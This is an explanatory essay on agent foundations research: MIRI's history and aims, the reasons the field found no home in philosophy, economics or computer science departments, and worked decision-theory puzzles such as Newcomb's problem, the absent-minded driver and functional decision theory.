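# Why agent foundations research found no home in philosophy, economics or computer science departments

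## What is agent foundations research?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an agent should reason and make decisions. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The research deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, and that others may be able to predict or copy. Its founders wanted to support the safe design of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the work developed after 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and on internet forums close to it.

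Rational decision-making is an old academic subject. Philosophers argue over what makes a choice rational, economists model people who choose well, and computer scientists write programs that choose. Even so, these disciplines mostly did not adopt agent foundations as a speciality, and the researchers' aims help explain why.

### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how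 to get a very capable AI system to pursue goals that are good for people.

For most of the next decade, the institute did more outreach than research. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and helped build an online community devoted to clear reasoning. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the conference in December 2012, and the institute changed its name to avoid being confused with the university (MIRI, 2013).

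MIRI changed its work along with its name. In a strategy statement that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Centres at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the outreach, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI chose mathematics partly because it expected academics to take to it. Many academics reject the premises of arguments about the future of AI, but a mathematician can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring whether it matters for safety. MIRI had been encouraged when Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and several other professional mathematicians read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online.

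The field recruited through workshops. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended the five workshops MIRI held that year, almost all of them under 30. Three held faculty posts. Fifteen had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. None was in economics, and only the joint doctorate was in philosophy, although philosophy had the longest record of work on some of these problems.

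### The technical agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme and gave it its name. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered more for making AI safe than for making it powerful, and that could not safely be left for a future AI to solve. The largest group, "highly reliable agent designs", had four topics.

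The first was realistic world-models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a stream of data: consider every environment that a computer could simulate, give the simpler ones more weight, and shift belief towards those that predict the data well. His predictor sits outside the environment and receives one bit at a time. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the prediction problem becomes when the environment contains the predictor and runs it. Answering this requires saying which environments contain a given program and what "simple" means among them. Goals raise a further difficulty. Suppose a machine's task is to make diamond, defined by its designers as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine's best model of the world is quantum-mechanical, something must determine which parts of that model count as atoms, and so as diamond.

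The next topic was decision theory, where the usual method is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the best. But a deterministic program's code rules out every action except the one it will take, and no accepted theory explains how to reason about what would happen if it took another.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about claims that already follow from what one knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box with one chute going in, two coming out, and an elaborate contraption inside that sends a ball to one exit or the other. A person might know every gear of the contraption and still be unable to tell where the ball will emerge, because tracing the path takes too long. Standard probability theory has no room for that person. It assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows the exit, an assumption called logical omniscience. (MIRI's researchers later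 produced a method of assigning probabilities to unproved claims, logical induction, which became their best-known result on this topic.)

The last topic, "Vingean reflection", is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and concerns a machine that designs a smarter successor. The machine cannot work out what the successor would do in every case, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of another system as strong as itself either. In formal logic, the machine therefore cannot justify its trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way.

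The agenda also covered machines that let their operators correct them and machines that learn what people value. At first "agent foundations" meant all of this, but Issawiki's *Agent foundations* suggests that people later often used the term for only the four topics above.

### Why anyone thought this would make AI safer

Soares and Fallenstein began from the limits of testing. They cited an experiment in which an automated search was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those computers would never have revealed that possibility. A machine smarter than its designers could find stranger shortcuts, with far more at stake, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand why a system should behave well, in addition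 to testing whether it did.

Such an understanding has two parts, in their account: a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start earlier. Their model for this work was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which would search the whole tree of possible moves and work backwards from the final positions. No computer can search that tree, but a programmer can use the description to see what a practical chess program approximates. Without it, one could hardly justify trusting the program's shortcuts.

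MIRI studied proofs and formal systems without expecting future AI to be a theorem prover. Soares and Fallenstein treated formal logic as a starting point where the difficulties show up clearly, and wrote that practical agents would eventually have to reason about their successors under uncertainty. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explicitly denied that they were imagining future AI systems "written in second-order logic". They worried that AI developers would be working with confused basic concepts of what an agent is, not that a particular machine would fail because it was bad at a certain puzzle.

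The chess analogy shows that an idealised theory can help engineers, but not that the theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application has preceded theory, and that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence. But they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system. A reader can find all four topics interesting without sharing that judgement about risk.

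### Agents inside the world

By 2019 Demski and Garrabrant had recast most of the agenda as a single question, which they called embedded agency. They introduced it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy is a robot in a room. Any model of the room that Emmy stores must be smaller than the room, and a complete model would have to include Emmy and whatever Emmy is about to do. Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as the furniture, and something in the room could alter or break them.

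Existing theory describes Alexei well. The cleanest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that stands outside its environment. For Emmy there is no comparable theory, and Demski and Garrabrant divided what is missing into four areas:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the thing it is modelling.
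- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor, or helper, that stays faithful to the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against the whole, as when a process set up to earn money for some purpose pursues money at the purpose's expense.

One of their examples shows how badly ordinary reasoning can go wrong here. A program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as it can. It has access to its own code. Before acting, it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If it found a proof of "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5, and the first half of the statement would be true. The second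 half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program did not take the $10. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the program can prove this much by examining its own code. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever a formal system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

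The usual definition of a good choice depends on what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. An agent that knows enough about itself can become unable to work that out, even for a choice that people make without any theory, such as picking up the larger of two banknotes.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had been arguing over a related problem since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed what you will do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would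 take that box alone. The predictor has gone, and nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value on the supposition that you perform it. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If you take one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and the million is probably there. If you take both, it probably is not:

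One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box, so the probability that it holds the million, p, is the same whichever act you are evaluating. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer whether the opaque box is full or empty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, an act can be auspicious (a sign of a good outcome) without being efficacious (a cause of one), and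 CDT judges acts only by their efficacy. Yet people who reason this way mostly leave with $1,000, while people who take one box mostly leave with a million.

Such accurate prediction is unrealistic among people but much less so among programs, because anyone with a copy of a program's code can run it and see what it does. Soares and Fallenstein used the case of a program playing against an exact copy of itself, where each must cooperate or defect and neither can influence the other. Causal reasoning leads each copy to defect, although they are certain to act alike and would both do better by cooperating. It is also unclear whether the other player still counts as a copy if someone has rewritten it in a different programming language, or if its choices match only 98 per cent of the time. MIRI's researchers wanted a decision rule that handled such cases. Wei Dai, who was not on MIRI's staff,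 had proposed updateless decision theory on the internet forum LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares later put forward functional decision theory.

### What a department provides

A university department pays people to work on one subject for their whole careers, often with tenure, so they keep their jobs even when the subject goes out of fashion. It trains doctoral students, some of whom later take similar posts. Its members referee one another's papers and sit on the panels that award research grants. These activities depend on one another. A student is unwise to write a thesis that no hiring committee will recognise, and a grant panel cannot judge a proposal without people who know the field.

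Agent foundations had to find jobs, reviewers and funding outside the usual academic channels. Its researchers relied on MIRI for jobs, but in June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave to work independently, because Yudkowsky and Soares had grown pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time. When Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, considered funding MIRI in 2016, it observed that the work "does not always fall within any specific academic subfield" and that few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. It had to commission its own reviewers, and for one paper it settled for a single external reviewer because suitable people were hard to find. It also expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it might support.

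Referees need to agree on what a good result looks like, and the field's own members see why that is difficult for their work. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It aims to understand something real, as a science does, but its methods are almost wholly mathematical, and Altair could not think of an experiment that would help. Altair cited Alan Turing as a precedent, because he worked out what computation is without building anything. One commenter replied that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes real agents, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. Mathematics journals and science journals would therefore both have reason to hesitate over such work.

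Some academics did read the work. Besides Gowers's comment, there were talks at Harvard and MIT in October 2013, and the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb visited a workshop that year. MIRI had found earlier academic research related to every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that its researchers could present their work in terms familiar to existing fields if they chose. But academics could read a paper, and even admire it, without hiring its author or supervising a thesis on it. In its review of that first year, MIRI wrote that its workshops had introduced many new researchers to the problems, but that less independent work had followed than it had hoped.

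## How do philosophy, economics and computer science each study decisions?

The formal theory of rational choice began in several disciplines. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to work out a person's degrees of belief and strength of desire from the bets they would take. John von Neumann, a mathematician who also shaped the design of early computers, wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The statistician Leonard Savage combined the two approaches in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Herbert Simon objected that real people could not do the calculations such theories seemed to require. He later won both the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics.

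### Representation theorems

Apart from Simon's, this work rests on representation theorems. These are proofs that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. In the usual modern presentation it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
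- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, if the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

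If a person's preferences obey all four, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. The proof does not assume that the person knows the numbers or calculates anything.

Savage's theory does not require known probabilities. In it, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and a person whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms behaves as if they had a utility function and probabilities for the states. One axiom is the sure-thing principle: if you would choose a plan on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, you should choose it without knowing. Savage also assumed that the act doesn't influence which state obtains,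 just as carrying an umbrella doesn't influence the weather. Philosophers call this act-state independence, and many of the later problems come from cases where it fails or where people disagree about whether it does.

### How the fields divided

Economists model agents as if they maximised a utility function. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes on his blog a common view in economics that preferring X to Y is simply being disposed to choose X when Y is available, and that the utility function summarises such dispositions. An economist who takes this view has little need to study how an agent reaches its choices and can focus instead on what happens when many agents interact. The main tool is equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950 as a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

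Economists use such models to explain behaviour and to design institutions. In an auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. If you bid below your true value, you may lose the item at a price you would gladly have paid, and if you bid above it, you may pay more than the item is worth to you. Honest bidding is best whatever the others do, so a seller can use the rule to find out who values the item most.

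Economists accept a new idea about rationality when it supports results of this kind. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) applied this standard to their own work on forgetful decision-makers. They wrote that only "an interesting model which clearly explains an economic phenomenon" could prove the work's relevance to economics, and they did not have one.

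Philosophers continued to ask what a person ought to choose, including in situations that nobody is likely to meet. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) dropped the assumption that the state of the world is independent of the act chosen, and set out the theory now called evidential decision theory (EDT). In 1969, Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem to show that two respectable principles, choosing the dominant act and maximising expected utility, could lead to opposite choices. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, David Lewis in 1981 and several others then developed causal decision theory (CDT), which favours the dominant act in Newcomb's problem.

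Much of the debate since has relied on hypothetical cases. In Andy Egan's 2007 case, you can press a button that will kill every psychopath. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you would rather live alongside them than die. You think it very unlikely that you are a psychopath, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Since pressing it would not make you a psychopath, CDT appears to favour pressing it, and many philosophers find that absurd. A defender of CDT must either explain why that reaction is mistaken or refine the theory.

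Philosophers also want general arguments, and they test those with cases. Some people defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem by arguing that it pays to be the sort of agent who does. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, answered with a reversed case in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if you are someone who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the reversed case, but those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthiness every day, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That would make one-boxing a good policy in our world, but the claim at issue was that it is rational in general. Schwarz also named the earlier philosophers who had proposed that rational agents should be able to bind themselves,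 and said where he agreed with them. Readers in the field expect anyone proposing a new theory to do the same.

Simon objected that choosing takes time and effort. He argued in the 1950s that a person cannot compare every option and does better to search until something good enough turns up. He called this satisficing, and the general subject became known as bounded rationality. Economists adopted parts of it, but computer scientists had to take the limits on computation into account, because a program that takes a thousand years to find the best move is useless. They study algorithms and prove how running time grows with the size of the problem.

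Computer scientists also prove regret bounds. Suppose a program picks one of ten options in each of 10,000 rounds, every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the program sees all ten payoffs after each round. Its regret is the total payoff of the best single option minus the program's own total. A simple method that shifts probability towards options with a good record keeps the expected regret below √(T ln N / 2), where T is the number of rounds and N the number of options. In this example the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the method has fixed the payoffs in advance, and it doesn't depend on the program having accurate beliefs.

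In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian combined the two concerns, good decisions and limited computation, in a definition of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a class of environments E if no other program that M can run has a higher expected utility in E. One of their examples was a mail sorter that must read each address before a deadline, so a slower but more accurate reading method may do worse. Since the exact optimum can depend on trivial details of the machine, they also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program running on M.

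Bounded optimality comes closer to agent foundations than anything in the older economics or philosophy, because it treats thinking as a process that runs on a physical machine and uses time and computing resources. But it leaves the hard reasoning to a designer outside the system, who knows the class of environments and compares the programs. Agent foundations researchers wanted to know how the agent itself should reason about a world that contains it.

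### The absent-minded driver

Writers in all three fields and on the forum LessWrong have discussed Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The second exit leads to his home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other, so he needs a single rule for both.

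If the rule is always to leave the highway he gets 0, and if it is always to continue he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On this plan he always comes to the first exit, and comes to the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three-fifths of the exits he sees would be first exits, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders what p should be from here on. If he is at the first exit, p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Altogether it is worth

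3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

His plan of p = 2/3 gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8. He seems to have a reason to leave the highway more often than he intended, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. Choosing a plan that he would not want to revise doesn't solve the problem, because the only such plan, p = 4/9, is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

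Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two sound principles. One is that a person who has made the best plan need not reconsider it unless their information or tastes change. The other is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given what they believe. Savage's theory does not resolve the conflict, because it requires states to be independent of acts, and whether the absent-minded driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

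### The economists' reply

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in 1997 with a set of responses. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox, and had already said so in 1996 at TARK, a conference that spans these fields. They objected that the calculation lets the driver choose p for both exits at once, when at one exit he can decide only what to do there. He should treat his behaviour at the other exit as settled. Suppose he takes it that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit:

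Leave now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), sums up the result as "one should do what one planned to do".

Piccione and Rubinstein had done the same calculation in their own paper and did not think it settled the matter. In their response to the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why the driver should not treat a change of mind now as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. They also thought the puzzle was sharpest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue, for a payoff of 1. But once he is at an exit, he assigns a probability of one-half to being at each exit, and leaving appears to be worth 2. The method of Aumann and colleagues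 supports no plan in this case, because the driver does better by leaving if he expects to continue at the other exit, and better by continuing if he expects to leave there.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa proposed ruling out such problems by describing them differently. In his version, two separate agents want the same thing, and chance decides which of them reaches the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that this game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, more than the driver can get from any plan.

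They ended without a resolution. They remarked that economists readily ignore the procedures people use to decide, and agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right approach would remain mysterious until there were "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players". Other economists, Deck and Sarangi (2006), tried to produce the driver's condition in experimental subjects in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*.

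### What the philosophers added

Philosophers connected the driver to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about belief. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. The puzzle is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" answer one-half, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one-third, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads. The driver who counts exits over many trips reasons like a thirder. A halfer at an exit would keep the probabilities he gave in the bar to each way the trip could end, so his plan would still be worth 4p − 3p² and he would have no reason to change it. In a draft called *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) concluded that halfers face no paradox.

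His fuller treatment in 2015 separated the question of what to believe from the question of how to decide. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023), by a philosopher and an economist, describes his results. A driver who follows EDT treats his current choice as evidence of what he does at both exits. If he is a halfer, he keeps p = 2/3. If he is a thirder, his probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), so the payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53.

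Following CDT, the driver treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. If he has thirder beliefs, the argument of Aumann and colleagues leads him to continue with probability 2/3. With halfer beliefs that argument fails, as Piccione and Rubinstein had noted. So whether he keeps to the original plan depends on which rule for belief is combined with which rule for choice. If he cannot randomise, CDT gives him no stable choice, because the surer he is that he continues at exits, the more likely it is that he has already passed one, and the better leaving looks.

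Each rule for belief has a drawback. Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a coin toss that determines whether a person reaches one decision point or two that look alike. At each point, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the only point and costs $1 if it is one of two. A halfer accepts every time, winning $1.10 on half the trips and losing $2 on the other half. Milano and Perea proved a related result, that a bookmaker can guarantee the driver a loss unless he updates as a thirder would. The bookmaker offers him some bets in the bar and others on the road, and he accepts them all. Milano and Perea therefore endorse continuing with probability 0.53 for a driver who decides on the road, although judged from the bar that plan is worth 1.28 and the best plan is worth 1.33. They accept that he cannot rationally commit himself in advance to either plan.

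### What the computer scientists added

Finding the driver's best plan takes a line of algebra. Computer scientists asked how much harder the computation becomes when an agent can forget many things at many points. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues treated the driver as one example of a large class of problems and gave practical reasons for studying that class. A designer may want a program to delete private data. Copies of one program may run on many devices that cannot communicate. An agent may also be in a simulation that someone else is running to test whether it can be trusted.

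In every such problem, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Tewolde and colleagues then studied how hard it is to find a plan that the agent would stick to under each of the philosophers' two workable combinations, EDT with halfing and CDT with thirding. With EDT and halfing, this is still NP-hard. With CDT and thirding, such plans are the points where the payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction the agent could move. Standard hill-climbing methods can be used to look for these points, but they may stop at a plan that is stable but far from the best.

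*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 61 such problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed on all but the tiny ones. Regret matching, which favours actions the agent would have gained by taking, found stable plans faster than the usual hill-climbing, often by orders of magnitude, and the plans were at least as good. The paper contributed a faster way to compute one of the standard answers, but did not address which plan is rational.

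### Wei Dai's use of the case

Wei Dai took up the puzzle in a 2009 LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation, so the driver follows the plan made in the bar. Dai wrote the situation as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, each time with a random input. The procedure calculates which rule gives the highest average payoff, which is to exit on a third of the possible inputs, and then follows it. It never needs the probability of being at the first exit. In a comment under the post, Dai wrote that UDT works but, for that reason, is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

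Dai asked why professional decision theorists had failed to reach this solution, and offered some guesses. It might be too simple and obvious to publish. Aumann, a game theorist, might have preferred an answer that looked like game theory. The professionals may have been thinking about human beings rather than an AI that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory. They may also have been treating the puzzle in isolation rather than as one of a family that a single rule might solve.

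"Failed" is too strong a word for the economists' work, since Aumann and colleagues also concluded that the driver should do as he planned, and Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The economists wanted to explain how that plan could also be the right choice for someone who reasons afresh at the exit. Dai wanted a general procedure that a programmer could give to a machine, and the driver problem was a test that UDT passed. One reader of the post wondered in a comment whether a forum with upvotes was a far more effective way to research decision theory than peer-reviewed journals.

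| Field | Central question | Accepted kind of evidence | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | How do people with given preferences behave, and what rules would lead to better results? | Models and theorems that explain behaviour or improve institutions; data and experiments | Journals, such as *Games and Economic Behavior* |
| Philosophy | What is it rational to choose, and why? | Verdicts on cases, general arguments, answers to earlier work | Journals, such as *Mind* and *Synthese* |
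| Computer science | What procedure finds a good decision, and at what cost? | Proofs about running time or regret; results on benchmarks | Refereed conferences, such as IJCAI |

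## What do functional and updateless decision theory say?

Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) only a month before applying it to the absent-minded driver. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in August 2009, Dai gave impatience as one motive, because forum members kept referring to a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who seemed unlikely to publish it soon. A commenter complained that nobody could make sense of references to an unpublished theory.

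Six days later Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary for readers who knew the background, and remarked that a proper account would take a small book. The institute he had founded released his manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares released a preprint on functional decision theory (FDT). According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, FDT has replaced TDT. MIRI's *New paper* explains that the first draft of the FDT paper was much longer, and that material cut from it became another paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus". None of the founding texts of TDT, UDT or FDT first appeared in a philosophy journal.

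### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's summary of TDT starts from a puzzle about belief. A calculator on Mars and another on Venus are about to multiply 123 by 456, and you know the exact physical state of each. By the usual rules for reasoning about cause and effect, once you know everything that went into two separate events, learning the outcome of one shouldn't change what you expect of the other. Yet if you haven't done the multiplication and you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator shows the same number. You learn something about Venus because you knew all the relevant facts about the machines but not the answer to the multiplication.

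Yudkowsky concluded that a causal diagram of your beliefs needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow from it to each display. Someone making a decision is also calculating, from beliefs and goals to an act. If a copy of that person runs the same calculation elsewhere, or a predictor works out its result in advance, the result also has an arrow to the copy's act or to the prediction. Under TDT, you choose as though you were controlling "the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", wherever it is run.

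Yudkowsky and Soares called this link subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function depend subjunctively on that function. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the answer had been different. Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, built by species that never met, would depend subjunctively on the same arithmetic without having any cause in common. But if the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other in either way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

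### The three rules

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote EDT, CDT and FDT as formulas that differ in only a few symbols. Each formula scores every available act *a*, and the agent takes the act with the highest score.

EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value, calculated from the agent's probabilities, P. The vertical bar means "given". ACT = a means the agent takes action a, and OBS = x means it has observed x.

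Supposing that the agent does a, EDT adjusts the probability of everything correlated with a, including things that happened earlier.

CDT also needs G, a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the "do" operator, which sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates every variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

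FDT applies the same operator to a different variable, FDT(P, G, x), which stands for the answer that the agent's own decision procedure gives when its inputs are P, G and x. The graph therefore has to show what depends on that answer, as well as what depends on the physical act. The procedure can use a model that includes the procedure without circularity, because the agent only needs a name for its output, not advance knowledge of it. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

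In Newcomb's problem, the CDT graph begins with the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. The predisposition affects both the act and the prediction, which also depends on whether the predictor gets this case right. The prediction affects the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act both affect the outcome, which fixes the payoff. Intervening on the act can change only the outcome and the payoff. The prediction stays the same, so CDT takes both boxes.

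The FDT graph replaces the predisposition in the other graph with the output of the decision function. Setting that output changes both the act and the prediction, so each option gets the same score as under EDT, and an agent following FDT takes one box. The agent assumes that if its answer were different, an accurate prediction of that answer would be different too, which doesn't require anything to travel back in time.

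The formulas also treat observations differently. EDT and CDT include OBS = x, so they discard every possibility that conflicts with what the agent has seen. The FDT formula has no such term. Instead, the observation determines which variable the agent sets. An agent that sees x sets the variable for its answer on seeing x. This makes no difference in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, because the agent observes nothing relevant.

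### The twin, the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and a perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. You both know that you reason the same way.

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box. CDT treats that choice as fixed, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins defect and get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is excellent evidence that your twin will cooperate too. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both choices depend on the same function, and you get $1,000,000 if it returns "cooperate" but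 only $1,000 if it returns "defect".

EDT and FDT disagree in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying. Being left to die would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

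Suppose she has driven you to the city. CDT tells you not to pay, since paying can no longer get you anything. EDT agrees, because you already know that you are safe and the only news in paying is that you are $1,000 poorer. An agent that can foresee this reasoning cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it behind. An agent following FDT sets the answer its procedure gives on reaching the city, and the driver's judgement in the desert depends on that answer:

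Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So it pays, and usually gets its lift.

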